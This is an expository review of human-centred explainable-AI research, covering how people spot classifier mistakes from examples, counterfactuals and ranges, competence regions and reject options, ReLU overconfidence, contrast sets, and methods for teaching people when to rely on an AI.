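People can recognise a mistake only if they have some idea of the right answer. Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, showed 96 English speakers handwritten digits in the familiar script and in Kannada, a script used in southern India. Each digit came with a network's label and the three training examples most similar to the digit. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that the label was correct.

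Participants recognised 77% of the network's mistakes on familiar digits, but only 43% on Kannada digits. They accepted almost all the correct labels on familiar digits and 90% on Kannada digits. The percentages for correct labels, and possibly those for mistakes, leave out people who chose the middle of the scale. Trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the scripts, although participants were much less able to recognise mistakes on Kannada digits.

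Every participant in Ford and Keane's experiment saw examples, so it cannot establish their conclusion that the examples did not help people find mistakes in the unfamiliar script. They describe earlier experiments by Kenny and others that did include people who saw no examples, but used only familiar digits. In those experiments, people who saw examples rated the network's mistakes as less wrong, though they still recognised them as mistakes.

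In a later experiment, Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, compared two ways of choosing the examples. They showed 98 people 36 Kannada digits, of which the network had mislabelled half. Every digit came with three training examples from the class that the network had predicted. For one group, these were the examples most similar to the digit. For the other group, a method called feature-guided neighbour selection chose them in three steps:

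1. Make a prototype of the predicted class by taking the median value of each pixel across its training pictures.
2. Find the parts of the picture that matter most to the network for that class.
3. Choose the three training pictures that differ least from the prototype in those parts.

| Measure | Most similar examples | Examples closer to the prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the network's mistakes (1 to 5) | 2.83 | 2.49 |
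| Agreement with its correct labels (1 to 5) | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Correct judgements of the label | 65% | 70% |
| Wrong judgements of the label | 21% | 17% |
| Time per digit | 15.7 seconds | 12.9 seconds |

The second group was better and faster at finding mistakes, and no more suspicious of correct labels. But the two groups did not differ significantly in how helpful they found the examples, how much they trusted the system or how satisfied they were, so asking only for their opinions would not have revealed the improvement.

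The better examples were nearly the opposite of boundary cases, since they were farther from the query and nearer the centre of the class. They probably worked better because typical examples make a mistake easier to see. If a network mistakes an untidy 4 for a 9, the most similar 9s in its training data will be untidy ones that look a lot like a 4, so the mistake looks reasonable beside them. It becomes obvious when the 4 is shown beside three typical 9s.

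This is evidence against using near hits alone to check a label, but not against showing examples from both sides of the boundary, because neither group saw examples from another class.

In an experiment that Delaney and colleagues describe, Carrie Cai and others asked 1,150 people to sketch everyday objects for a program to recognise. Some participants then saw other people's sketches of the same object, such as an avocado, while others saw similar sketches of different objects, such as a pear or a potato. When the program had failed to recognise the sketch, examples of the same object improved people's ratings of their own understanding and of the program's ability, but examples of other objects did not.

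This result counts against near misses, but those participants could see examples from three different classes at once, which may have confused them. A single near miss might have worked better. The ratings also measured whether people felt they understood the program, not whether they could predict its behavior.

People may struggle partly because they don't know which details to compare. Kenny, Delaney and Keane (2023), in *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting*, linked parts of a photograph to matching parts of similar training photographs. The examples changed people's sense of whether an ambiguous photograph's label was correct only when the matching parts were highlighted. This study also used similar examples rather than near misses, but highlighting would be easy to add to a near miss.

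Doctors may need less help of this kind. Suresh, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs*, watched 14 physicians check a network that sorted heartbeats into four types. When the physicians saw which parts of a heartbeat had mattered most to the output, they often found reasons to accept a wrong label. When they saw the most similar heartbeats from several classes, they could often work out which medical differences had split the network's prediction between classes. They could also make their own boundary cases with an editor that let them change a heartbeat and see the new output. The study was small and qualitative, and it tested the examples and the editor together, so the benefit of each is unknown.

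### People don't make the smallest change

Most methods for generating counterfactuals search for the smallest change that alters the label. Delaney and colleagues tested whether people do the same. They gave 42 computer science students 50 handwritten digits that a network had misclassified, such as a 5 labeled as a 3, and told them both the network's label and the correct one. The students then edited the images to help the program label them correctly. The researchers asked half the students to make the smallest changes they could. Four algorithms, including Wachter and colleagues' method, generated counterfactuals for the same digits.

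The students changed the pictures much more than three of the four algorithms did. The fourth, which searches inside a generative model, made changes about as large as the students'. Students told to change as little as possible made smaller edits, but these were still larger than the three algorithms' edits.

The students' digits were also more typical of the correct class than the algorithms' versions. The researchers measured this by running the network repeatedly with random parts switched off. The network gave the correct class an average probability of 0.94 for the students' digits, and between 0.33 and 0.66 for the algorithms' versions. Five more people did the same task with sketches of objects. When the network mistook a helicopter for a mushroom, they added rotor blades, while the algorithms made changes to a few pixels that were hard to see.

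Delaney and colleagues take this as evidence that people prefer counterfactuals based on prototypes, but the students made counterfactuals and did not learn from them. Their task was to help a program read a 5, so it made sense to draw a clear 5. The editing tool apparently had no button for testing the result on the network, so students could not know when they had changed the digit enough. The researchers also averaged all the students' edits of each digit into one picture before comparing it with the algorithms' versions, and averaging can make a picture look more typical by smoothing out individual quirks.

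Some evidence also favours small changes. In an experiment by Kuhl and others, described in *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions* (VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024), people learned an abstract game faster from the closest counterfactuals than from more plausible ones.

Whether the smallest change is best therefore depends on what the explanation is for. A clear 5 would not help measure the network's sensitivity. But someone who wants to know what was wrong with a badly written 5 will learn more from a finished stroke than from a few grey pixels. An explanation could include both a small visible change and a typical 5. Rabold and colleagues' participants chose a similar combination for arches when they could pick two explanations.

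### Ranges instead of single points

VanNostrand and colleagues tested regional counterfactuals, which give ranges like explanation cards do, on 252 people who played refused loan applicants. Half of the explanations gave a single approved point, such as a monthly income of $854. The others gave a range for each feature, such as an income between $412 and $1,013, and guaranteed approval to anyone whose features all fell within the ranges. Both kinds were true counterfactuals of a random forest, so this experiment bears more directly on boundary cases than the experiments that used similar examples.

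Participants answered twelve questions of three kinds: picking the change most likely to lead to approval, predicting the decision on another application, and identifying which feature of an approved application could change the least before approval was lost. Those shown ranges got 9.24 questions right on average, and those shown single points got 5.46. Ranges also led to higher ratings of understanding, satisfaction and trust. Presenting the explanation as a table, a sentence or a diagram made no significant difference to the number of correct answers, but people with diagrams finished about two minutes sooner than people with sentences.

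The gap is very large, but the questions favoured the ranges. The researchers wrote them from the explanation on the screen at the time. For example, to ask which feature could change least without altering the decision, they moved one value close to the end of its approved range. A participant with a single point could not see where that range ended. Guessing would give a score of about 4.3, if either degree of "likely" counts as correct in the prediction questions, so single points gave people little they could use.

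The result therefore shows that people can read and apply a range, which is what an applicant with an explanation card needs to do. In their comments, 45 of the 125 people shown single points said they judged an application by whether it was close to the approved one. But an application can be close to an approved one and still fail, as the lender with the refused income band showed. People shown ranges usually checked whether the numbers fell inside them, and some wrote about how much "wiggle room" a feature had.

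Of the 252 participants, 69 were also confused about why the suggested values would lead to approval, for example when the advice was to have a lower income and ask for a larger loan. VanNostrand and colleagues suggest that people need a justification for such advice, since there may be a sound reason behind it. But the confusion may also be an early sign that someone has spotted a fault in the model. If a lender's model approves people because they earn less, its decision boundary may be in the wrong place. An explanation that makes people suspicious of such a model is useful, even if it lowers their trust.

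Researchers can tell whether people learn anything lasting from ranges only if they test them without the explanation on screen. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, did this with 236 people and a model that estimates house prices. Because the model outputs a price rather than a class, they created a boundary by asking what would lower the estimate by €50,000. One group saw no explanation, a second saw scores for how much each feature had contributed to the estimate, a third saw a single counterfactual, and a fourth saw a counterfactual with ranges.

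The experiment had three parts:

1. For 20 houses, participants saw the model's estimate and the explanation, and guessed the true price. The group with ranges came closer than the group without explanations, by about a sixth of a standard deviation. The other two groups did not do significantly better than the group without explanations.
2. For another 20 houses, they saw neither the estimate nor the explanation until they had guessed both the true price and the model's estimate. The groups did not differ significantly on either guess.
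3. For 30 more houses, they chose whether to rely on the model or on themselves. The group with ranges relied on the model more often than the group without explanations, but not when three of the ten features were hidden.

Ranges thus helped people use an estimate they could see and made them rely on the model more, but there is no sign that they helped people predict the model's estimate. Of the three kinds of explanation, only ranges did significantly better than no explanation. The three did not differ significantly from one another, although Röber and colleagues call ranges superior to the other two.

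People's ratings of how useful an explanation is need similar caution, because a high rating doesn't show that anyone could act on the explanation successfully. In *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI*, Singh, Miller and colleagues (2024) call an explanation actionable if people can use it to identify actions that would change the decision. They developed seven questions for rating this and tried them on prototypes, counterfactuals and explanations that recommend specific actions, for decisions about loans and about which employees were likely to resign. The ratings differed between the kinds of explanation and agreed with people's own judgements.

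None of these experiments showed near misses, near hits and prototypes to separate groups and then tested every group on new inputs. Herchenbach and others have proposed showing experts all three together, but Ford and Keane warned in 2022 that no user study supported the proposal. A fair test would include a group that sees no examples, and would remove the examples before asking for predictions. It would also need to include enough of the classifier's mistakes to show whether people had learned to find them or only to agree with the classifier.

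## Where a system's competence ends

To catch a classifier's mistakes, people need some idea of its competence region, the set of inputs on which it is right often enough for a stated purpose. The edge of that region is not the same as the decision boundary.

### A required rate of correct answers

Choosing a required rate, τ, makes "often enough" exact:

competence region = all inputs x for which the chance that the output is correct is at least τ

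The definition uses a chance because two applicants with the same income and savings may behave differently. Suppose the invented lender somehow learned how everyone would have repaid, including the people it refused. It found that the share of applicants with score s who would repay is

1 / (1 + e^(-4s))

Half of the applicants who score exactly 0 would repay. Among those who score -0.6, like the refused applicant at (4, 2), only 8% would, so refusing them is correct 92% of the time. She is inside the competence region if the required rate of correct decisions is 90%, but outside it if the rate is 95%.

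| Required rate | Scores outside the competence region |
|---|---|
| 80% | -0.35 to 0.35 |
| 90% | -0.55 to 0.55 |
| 95% | -0.74 to 0.74 |

The decision boundary stays at a score of 0 in every row, in the middle of the band where the lender is not competent. The edges of the competence region are two other lines, where the decision doesn't change. If everyone who scored above 0 repaid and everyone below 0 defaulted, the lender would be competent right up to its decision boundary. The lender's formula is the same in both cases, so nobody could tell them apart without knowing who repays.

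The error rate that should count as a weakness depends on how much harm a mistake could do. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) looked for kinds of question that language models often get wrong. They counted a kind if the model got at least a third of the answers wrong. They add that in medical diagnosis, a quarter may be enough to justify warning people.

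### Four applicants

A classifier can be right or wrong about an input, whether the input is near the decision boundary or far from it.

| Income | Savings | Score | Decision | Outcome | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $48,000 | $2,000 | +0.04 | approved | repays | near and right |
| $47,000 | $2,000 | -0.04 | refused | would have repaid | near and wrong |
| $90,000 | $10,000 | +8.2 | approved | repays | far and right |
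| $300,000 | $2,000 | +20.2 | approved | defaults | far and wrong |

The lender was right about the first applicant, but only 54% of people with her score repay, so she is outside the competence region at all three rates above. The second applicant is the same kind of close call with the opposite result. The third is a typical approval.

The last applicant is a songwriter who earned $300,000 from one hit and will earn almost nothing next year. The lender has never dealt with anyone like him. His application is farther from the boundary than any other in the table, and the pair at $47,000 and $48,000 does not reveal the problem.

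His default doesn't prove that he is outside the competence region, since good borrowers sometimes default too. To find out, the lender would need to know how many people with large one-off incomes repay, and it has no such records.

### Handing over close calls

For applicants like those the lender has seen before, distance to the boundary is still useful. The lender can decide the clear cases itself and pass the close ones to a person. Engineers call this a reject option, and the standard rule for it comes from C. K. Chow:

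abstain if (chance of an error) × (cost of an error) is greater than the cost of abstaining

If a wrong decision costs the lender $5,000 and a manual review costs $500, the lender should review every applicant for whom the chance of a wrong decision is above 10%. Those are the applicants who score between -0.55 and 0.55, so the first two in the table go to a reviewer.

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary's results suggest that a similar rule could work for neural networks, since the digits their networks misread almost always lay close to the boundary. But abstaining helps only if the reviewer can do better than the classifier. If income and savings aren't enough to tell whether someone will repay, a person who sees only those two figures will do no better than the formula. The reviewer needs more information, such as from a conversation with the applicant.

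The rule also needs a realistic estimate of the chance of an error. Suppose the lender fitted its repayment curve to past applicants who all earned less than $120,000. For the songwriter, the curve gives a chance of default of about 1 in 10^35, so the lender will approve him without a review, even if a review costs only a cent.

### Confidence far from the data

Many neural networks make high-confidence predictions on inputs far from their training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for networks built from ReLU units. If all the features of almost any input are multiplied by the same number, the network's confidence in one of the classes approaches 100% as that number grows.

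The proof relies on the shape of these networks:

1. A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of pieces with flat sides. Within each piece, every class score is a simple weighted sum, like the lender's.
2. Someone who moves outwards in a straight line can pass through only so many pieces. Eventually they enter one that goes on forever, and they never leave it.
3. In that last piece, the gap between the top score and the others keeps growing with distance, unless two classes have identical weights there, which is very unlikely.
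4. Softmax turns a growing gap into a probability close to 1.

With two classes, a gap of 1 between the scores gives a confidence of 73%, a gap of 5 gives 99.3% and a gap of 10 gives 99.995%. This confidence doesn't depend on whether the network was trained on similar inputs, so a reject option cannot catch these inputs, as Hein and colleagues point out. Dividing all the scores by a constant before applying softmax, a common correction for overconfidence, doesn't help either, because the gap still grows without limit.

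Some classifiers do become less confident far from their data. In a radial basis function network, each training example adds to the scores of nearby inputs, and its influence fades with distance. Far from every example, all the scores are close to 0, so with ten classes, each gets a probability of about 10%, and a reject option would work as intended.

The theorem applies only to features that can grow without limit, such as income. Pixel brightness has a maximum, so the theorem doesn't directly cover pictures. Other researchers had nevertheless found that image networks were often confident about pictures unlike any in their training data.

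To reduce this, Hein and colleagues filled half of each training batch with noise images and trained the network to give every class the same probability on them. In a stronger version, they searched around each noise image for the point where the network was most confident and trained on that point instead. This made the networks much less confident on noise and on pictures from unrelated collections, while the error rate on the original task stayed about the same. A similar treatment might not help the lender, because the songwriter's application is a valid form with one unusual number and doesn't look like noise.

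The lender could also check data support, meaning how close an application is to past ones. The songwriter's income is at least $180,000 above that of any past applicant, so a rule to review applications far from past ones would catch him. However, neither check finds mistakes on familiar inputs far from the boundary, which a classifier can make if it ignores a feature it should use.

### Contrast sets

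Finding those mistakes requires correct labels. Gardner and colleagues call their expert-edited test inputs contrast sets, and recommend that the people who built a dataset also write the edits:

1. List the abilities that the dataset is meant to test.
2. Draw some inputs at random from the test set.
3. Make small changes to each one, chosen from the list, so that the correct answer changes but the style and any accidental clues stay the same.

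For example, replacing "once" with "before" in a sentence about an astronaut's career reverses the order of two events. The experts make these edits without looking at any model's answers, so that they don't tailor them to one model's weaknesses. For many datasets, one person could produce about 1,000 edited inputs in a week.

A contrast set tests whether the output changes with the correct label, so it can expose excessive invariance, which a search for adversarial examples cannot.

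Gardner and colleagues also propose a strict measure called contrast consistency, the share of sets in which the model gets every input right. If a model gets 90% of inputs right and its mistakes are independent, it will get all four inputs in a set right only 66% of the time. A model that relies on an accidental clue will do worse, because the clue stays in place while the answer changes.

If a model misclassifies an edited input in a contrast set, its decision boundary differs from the true class boundary near that input. Even a model that classifies the whole set correctly may have other errors nearby, because nobody can write every possible edit. The edited inputs also lie unusually close to the true boundary, so a model's accuracy on them may be well below its accuracy in ordinary use. Accuracy on a contrast set therefore doesn't measure how large the model's region of competence is.

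Gardner and colleagues reported drops of up to 25% for models from 2020 or earlier, and today's language models are far more capable. The researchers also published their contrast sets, so later models may have been trained on them, and a fair test of a current model would need new edits. Current models can still treat nearly identical cases inconsistently, as GPT-5.2 did when researchers swapped the men and women in a driving dilemma. But that dilemma had no agreed correct answer, so the inconsistency doesn't show that the model's boundary was misplaced.

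### Learning where a system makes mistakes

*Beyond Accuracy: The Role of Mental Models in Human-AI Team Performance* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) calls the line between the inputs a system gets right and those it gets wrong the "error boundary", and warns against confusing it with the decision boundary. People who receive a system's advice need to know roughly where its error boundary lies to tell when to overrule the advice.

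People don't always notice on their own where a system's competence ends. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* describes a study in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses used AI predictions to judge how likely patients were to need urgent care. The algorithm struggled with some cases that nurses found easy without it. According to AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, nurses who saw its misleading predictions consistently misjudged those cases too. Further analysis suggested that they did not reliably recognise whether a prediction was right or wrong.

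Bansal and colleagues used a game to study how people learn an AI's error boundary. Players checked objects on an assembly line for defects, with advice from an AI called Marvin. Accepting Marvin's advice earned them 4 cents if the advice was right and lost them 16 cents if it was wrong. They could also press a button that gave the right answer but earned nothing. Players could not judge the objects themselves, so they could earn money only by learning when Marvin made mistakes.

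With these payoffs, if Marvin is right with probability p, accepting its advice earns 4p - 16(1 - p) cents on average. This is positive only when p is above 80%, which is therefore the required rate. The best strategy was to accept Marvin's advice inside the competence region for that rate and press the button everywhere else.

In one version, Marvin was wrong only about small circles. One player learned to overrule it on small red circles, later on small blue ones, and needed about 45 rounds to work out that colour didn't matter. Someone who expected a rule of this kind could have learned it from four objects: a small red circle and a small blue one, which Marvin gets wrong, and a large red circle and a small red square, which it gets right. The last two are near misses in Winston's sense, since each differs from the small red circle in one respect.

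Twenty-five paid participants played each version. Players earned less when Marvin's errors followed a more complicated rule, such as "red squares and small circles", and when the objects had more features. They also did worse when the errors were partly random. If Marvin was wrong about 70% or 85% of the objects covered by the rule and never about the rest, players still improved with practice. If it was wrong about 85% of the objects covered and 15% of the others, they barely improved, and only about half made the best choice.

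The payoffs may explain part of that last result. When Marvin made errors both inside and outside the rule, accepting its advice on an object outside the rule earned 1 cent on average, compared with 4 cents when its errors followed the rule exactly. Players therefore had little reason to trust it even where it was usually right. Bansal and colleagues also removed the lowest-scoring quarter of players to exclude careless ones, which may have removed some who tried to learn the rule and failed.

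They advise considering more than accuracy when choosing a system. One with slightly lower accuracy but simple, consistent errors may lead to better decisions, because people can learn when to overrule it. For the same reason, people can do worse after an update that makes a system more accurate. This happened in an earlier experiment they describe, where the update introduced errors in cases where people had learned to trust the system.

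*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a combat game in which the researchers made an AI fail in specific situations, such as when an enemy was in the bottom left quarter of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Players who understood when the AI would fail could switch it off at those moments. They could also keep it inside its competence region by positioning their own units to draw enemies out of that quarter.

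An error boundary can be learnable even if it doesn't match human intuition. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI to draw diagrams. The AI failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the AI on a task with a 50-cent reward.

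The average bid fell from 27 cents after one failure to 24 after three and 21 after five. The researchers had expected failures on simple diagrams to lower bids more than failures on complex ones, but the average bids were 23 and 25 cents respectively, which was not a significant difference. They suggest that it matters how clearly people can see what a system is good at, and that both patterns of failure were equally easy to see. The experiment did not vary clarity, so this explanation still needs to be tested.

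### A teaching example, a radius and two contrasting cases

Players of the game had to learn by trial and error when Marvin was wrong. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2022) presents a method for teaching people about an AI's errors in advance, using cases from inside and outside its area of competence.

The assumption is that people generalise from examples. Someone who has seen the AI fail on one question will expect it to fail on similar questions, and will fall back on old habits for everything else. The radius is how far the lesson from an example extends. If it is too small, the lesson covers hardly any new questions, but if it is too large, the lesson covers some questions on which it is wrong.

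An algorithm chooses the examples from a collection of questions with known answers:

1. For each question, work out whether the person or the AI is more likely to be right. This determines whether the person should rely on the AI.
2. For each possible example and radius, check what share of the questions within the radius have the same best choice as the example. Discard the combination if the share is below a set minimum.
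3. Keep the combination that would most reduce the combined errors of the person and the AI, then repeat to find the next one.

In each resulting region, people either should or should not rely on the AI. Each region comes with two contrasting cases, the least similar question still inside it and one just outside, where the opposite choice is best.

The task was to answer questions about short passages from Wikipedia. In one lesson, a person answered a question about two groups of flowering plants, or let the AI answer it, and then learned the correct answer and the AI's answer. The person then saw contrasting cases, with a passage about citric acid and clementines just inside the region, where the AI was wrong, and a passage about an aquifer in Nebraska just outside, where it was right. The screen also listed words typical of the region, such as "genus" and "shrubs". Finally, the person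 wrote a rule in their own words, for instance that the AI is bad at chemistry and flowers but not at geology or geography.

The two cases work like a pair of boundary cases, but for the AI's errors. The loan applicants at $47,000 and $48,000 differ only in income, whereas clementines and an aquifer have almost nothing in common, so comparing clementines with an aquifer doesn't isolate the reason for the change. People have to guess the theme of the region, with the list of words to help them.

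### What the trial found

Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag tested the method on three groups of 50 people. The first group had nine lessons of this kind. The second had lessons in which LIME highlighted the important words, without contrasting cases or a description of the region. The third had no lessons, but it was the only group that could see the AI's answer to each test question before deciding whether to use it.

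Everyone then answered 15 questions. The AI would get seven of them right and eight wrong. Scores range from 0 to 100 and measure how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct one.

| Average score | Contrasting cases | LIME lessons | No lessons, AI's answers shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 58.2 | 52.9 | 57.6 |
| Questions people answered themselves | 67.6 | 56.9 | 57.6 |
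| Questions they left to the AI | 50.7 | 48.1 | 57.8 |

Of the 50 people taught with contrasting cases, 25 wrote down the right lessons, compared with 14 of the 50 taught with LIME. The contrasting-cases group also did better than an untaught group on the questions they chose to answer themselves, but worse on the questions they left to the AI, so these two groups had almost the same overall score.

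The AI alone would have scored 46.7 on the test, and people would have averaged the same by leaving random questions to it. The taught group's 50.7 is barely better. Even those who had written the right lessons scored only 53.4 on these questions, although their notes were on the screen throughout the test.

The comparison with the untaught group is hard to interpret. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag suggest that people who could see the AI's answer may have pressed the button whenever they agreed with it, to save effort. This would add easy questions to those they left to the AI and raise the score on them. The questions they answered themselves would then be harder, which could explain part of the taught group's apparent advantage on those questions. The comparison with LIME is fairer, since neither group in it could see the AI's answers.

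People who wrote the right lessons scored 9 points higher overall than those who did not. That may be because the lessons helped, or because careful people both write better lessons and answer more questions correctly.

The AI was also simulated. The researchers sorted the passages into 11 topics and made the AI always right on some topics and always wrong on the others. They had first examined one of the best real models for this task, but its errors formed only a few small regions. This kind of teaching needs errors that cluster in places people can recognise, and a good model may have few such clusters.

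### Describing the regions in words

Half the participants had failed to work out the regions for themselves, so Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) used a language model to describe the regions in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*. Their method first looks for regions of an embedding where people rely on the AI too much or too little. The language model then receives 15 examples from inside a region and 5 from outside, and writes a short description of what sets the region apart.

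The next step also uses contrasting cases, here to correct the language model. The method finds the example outside the region that best fits the description and the example inside that fits it worst. The language model receives both and writes a new description. One region contained pictures of highways at night without cars, but the first description did not mention that there were no cars. After the method found a picture of a busy city street at night, the description changed to cover only clear roads. In another test, the model described a set of pictures as "fruit" when it received only examples from inside the set, and as "apple" when it also received examples from outside.

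The researchers tried the lessons on two tasks, with about 50 people in each group. In the first, people looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs with help from an image model. In the second, they answered multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model.

| Correct answers | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
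| Both, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Both, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Both, advice on each question but no lessons | 81.4% | 69.8% |

The lessons significantly improved accuracy on the traffic lights. A simpler course, which used regions from another method and did not describe them, led to 80.4% accuracy. The difference between the two courses could be due to chance, so the benefit may come partly from practice with feedback.

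The lessons made no difference on the exam questions. Advice on each question about whether to use the AI seemed to make people less accurate, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues suggest that the lessons didn't help because GPT-3.5 was much better than the participants and its explanations often expressed uncertainty.

### Predicting failures

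Stringham and colleagues investigated why the lessons had failed with the language model. One possibility was that its mistakes were too scattered to teach. To check, they grouped questions by subject and calculated two figures for each group:

coverage = wrong answers in the group / all wrong answers

error ratio = wrong answers in the group / right answers in the group

A group of questions is worth teaching if it has a high error ratio and covers a large share of the model's mistakes. On school maths problems, five of the 49 skills in the dataset had an error ratio of at least 0.5 for GPT-3.5, and together they covered 37.6% of its mistakes. For the stronger GPT-4o, only one skill had a ratio that high, and it covered 11.2%. For highly accurate models, the researchers suggest looking for patterns with lower error ratios, which means warning people about questions that the model usually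 gets right.

Another possibility was that the descriptions were poor. Stringham and colleagues rated how well automatically written descriptions matched the known patterns, on a scale from 1 to 5. The 2023 method never averaged more than 3.25. Simply giving a language model all the wrong answers and asking what they had in common usually did better, and reached 4.47 in one case.

Stringham and colleagues also questioned whether accuracy was the right measure of success. Someone may learn that GPT-3.5 is unreliable on a subject and still get the question wrong, because they don't know the answer either. So they asked 20 people only to say, for each of 20 questions, whether they would use the AI, would not use it or were uncertain. The participants then learned the same descriptions as in the 2023 study and judged the same 20 questions again.

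Eighteen of the 20 participants improved. The average improvement was nearly as large as the typical spread between people's scores (Cohen's d = 0.88). But the study had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the questions a second time. The participants were doctoral students in language processing and their friends. GPT-3.5 was already an old model by then.

The scoring may also have favoured the lessons. Five questions matched none of the descriptions, and the right answer to these was apparently "uncertain". Nobody got any of them right before the lessons, because participants could not know which descriptions they were about to learn. Afterwards, they got 63% right. If these were five of the 20 questions, this change alone would raise the average score by about 16 points. That could account for much of the average gain, which was 11 points for participants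 with graduate training in computer science and 20 points for the others.

The share of correct predictions rose for two subjects that the descriptions mentioned, from 13% to 87% for global facts and from 60% to 92% for elementary maths. It fell for two subjects that they did not mention, from 50% to 8% for machine learning and from 64% to 12% for moral scenarios.

Stringham and colleagues think that people applied the descriptions too broadly. One description suggested that GPT-3.5 does well on sociology-related questions, and participants may have assumed that this included moral scenarios. They predicted failure on moral scenarios 16 times before the lessons but only three times afterwards. Showing them a moral question as a contrasting case, just outside the sociology region, might have prevented this mistake, but the study did not test that.
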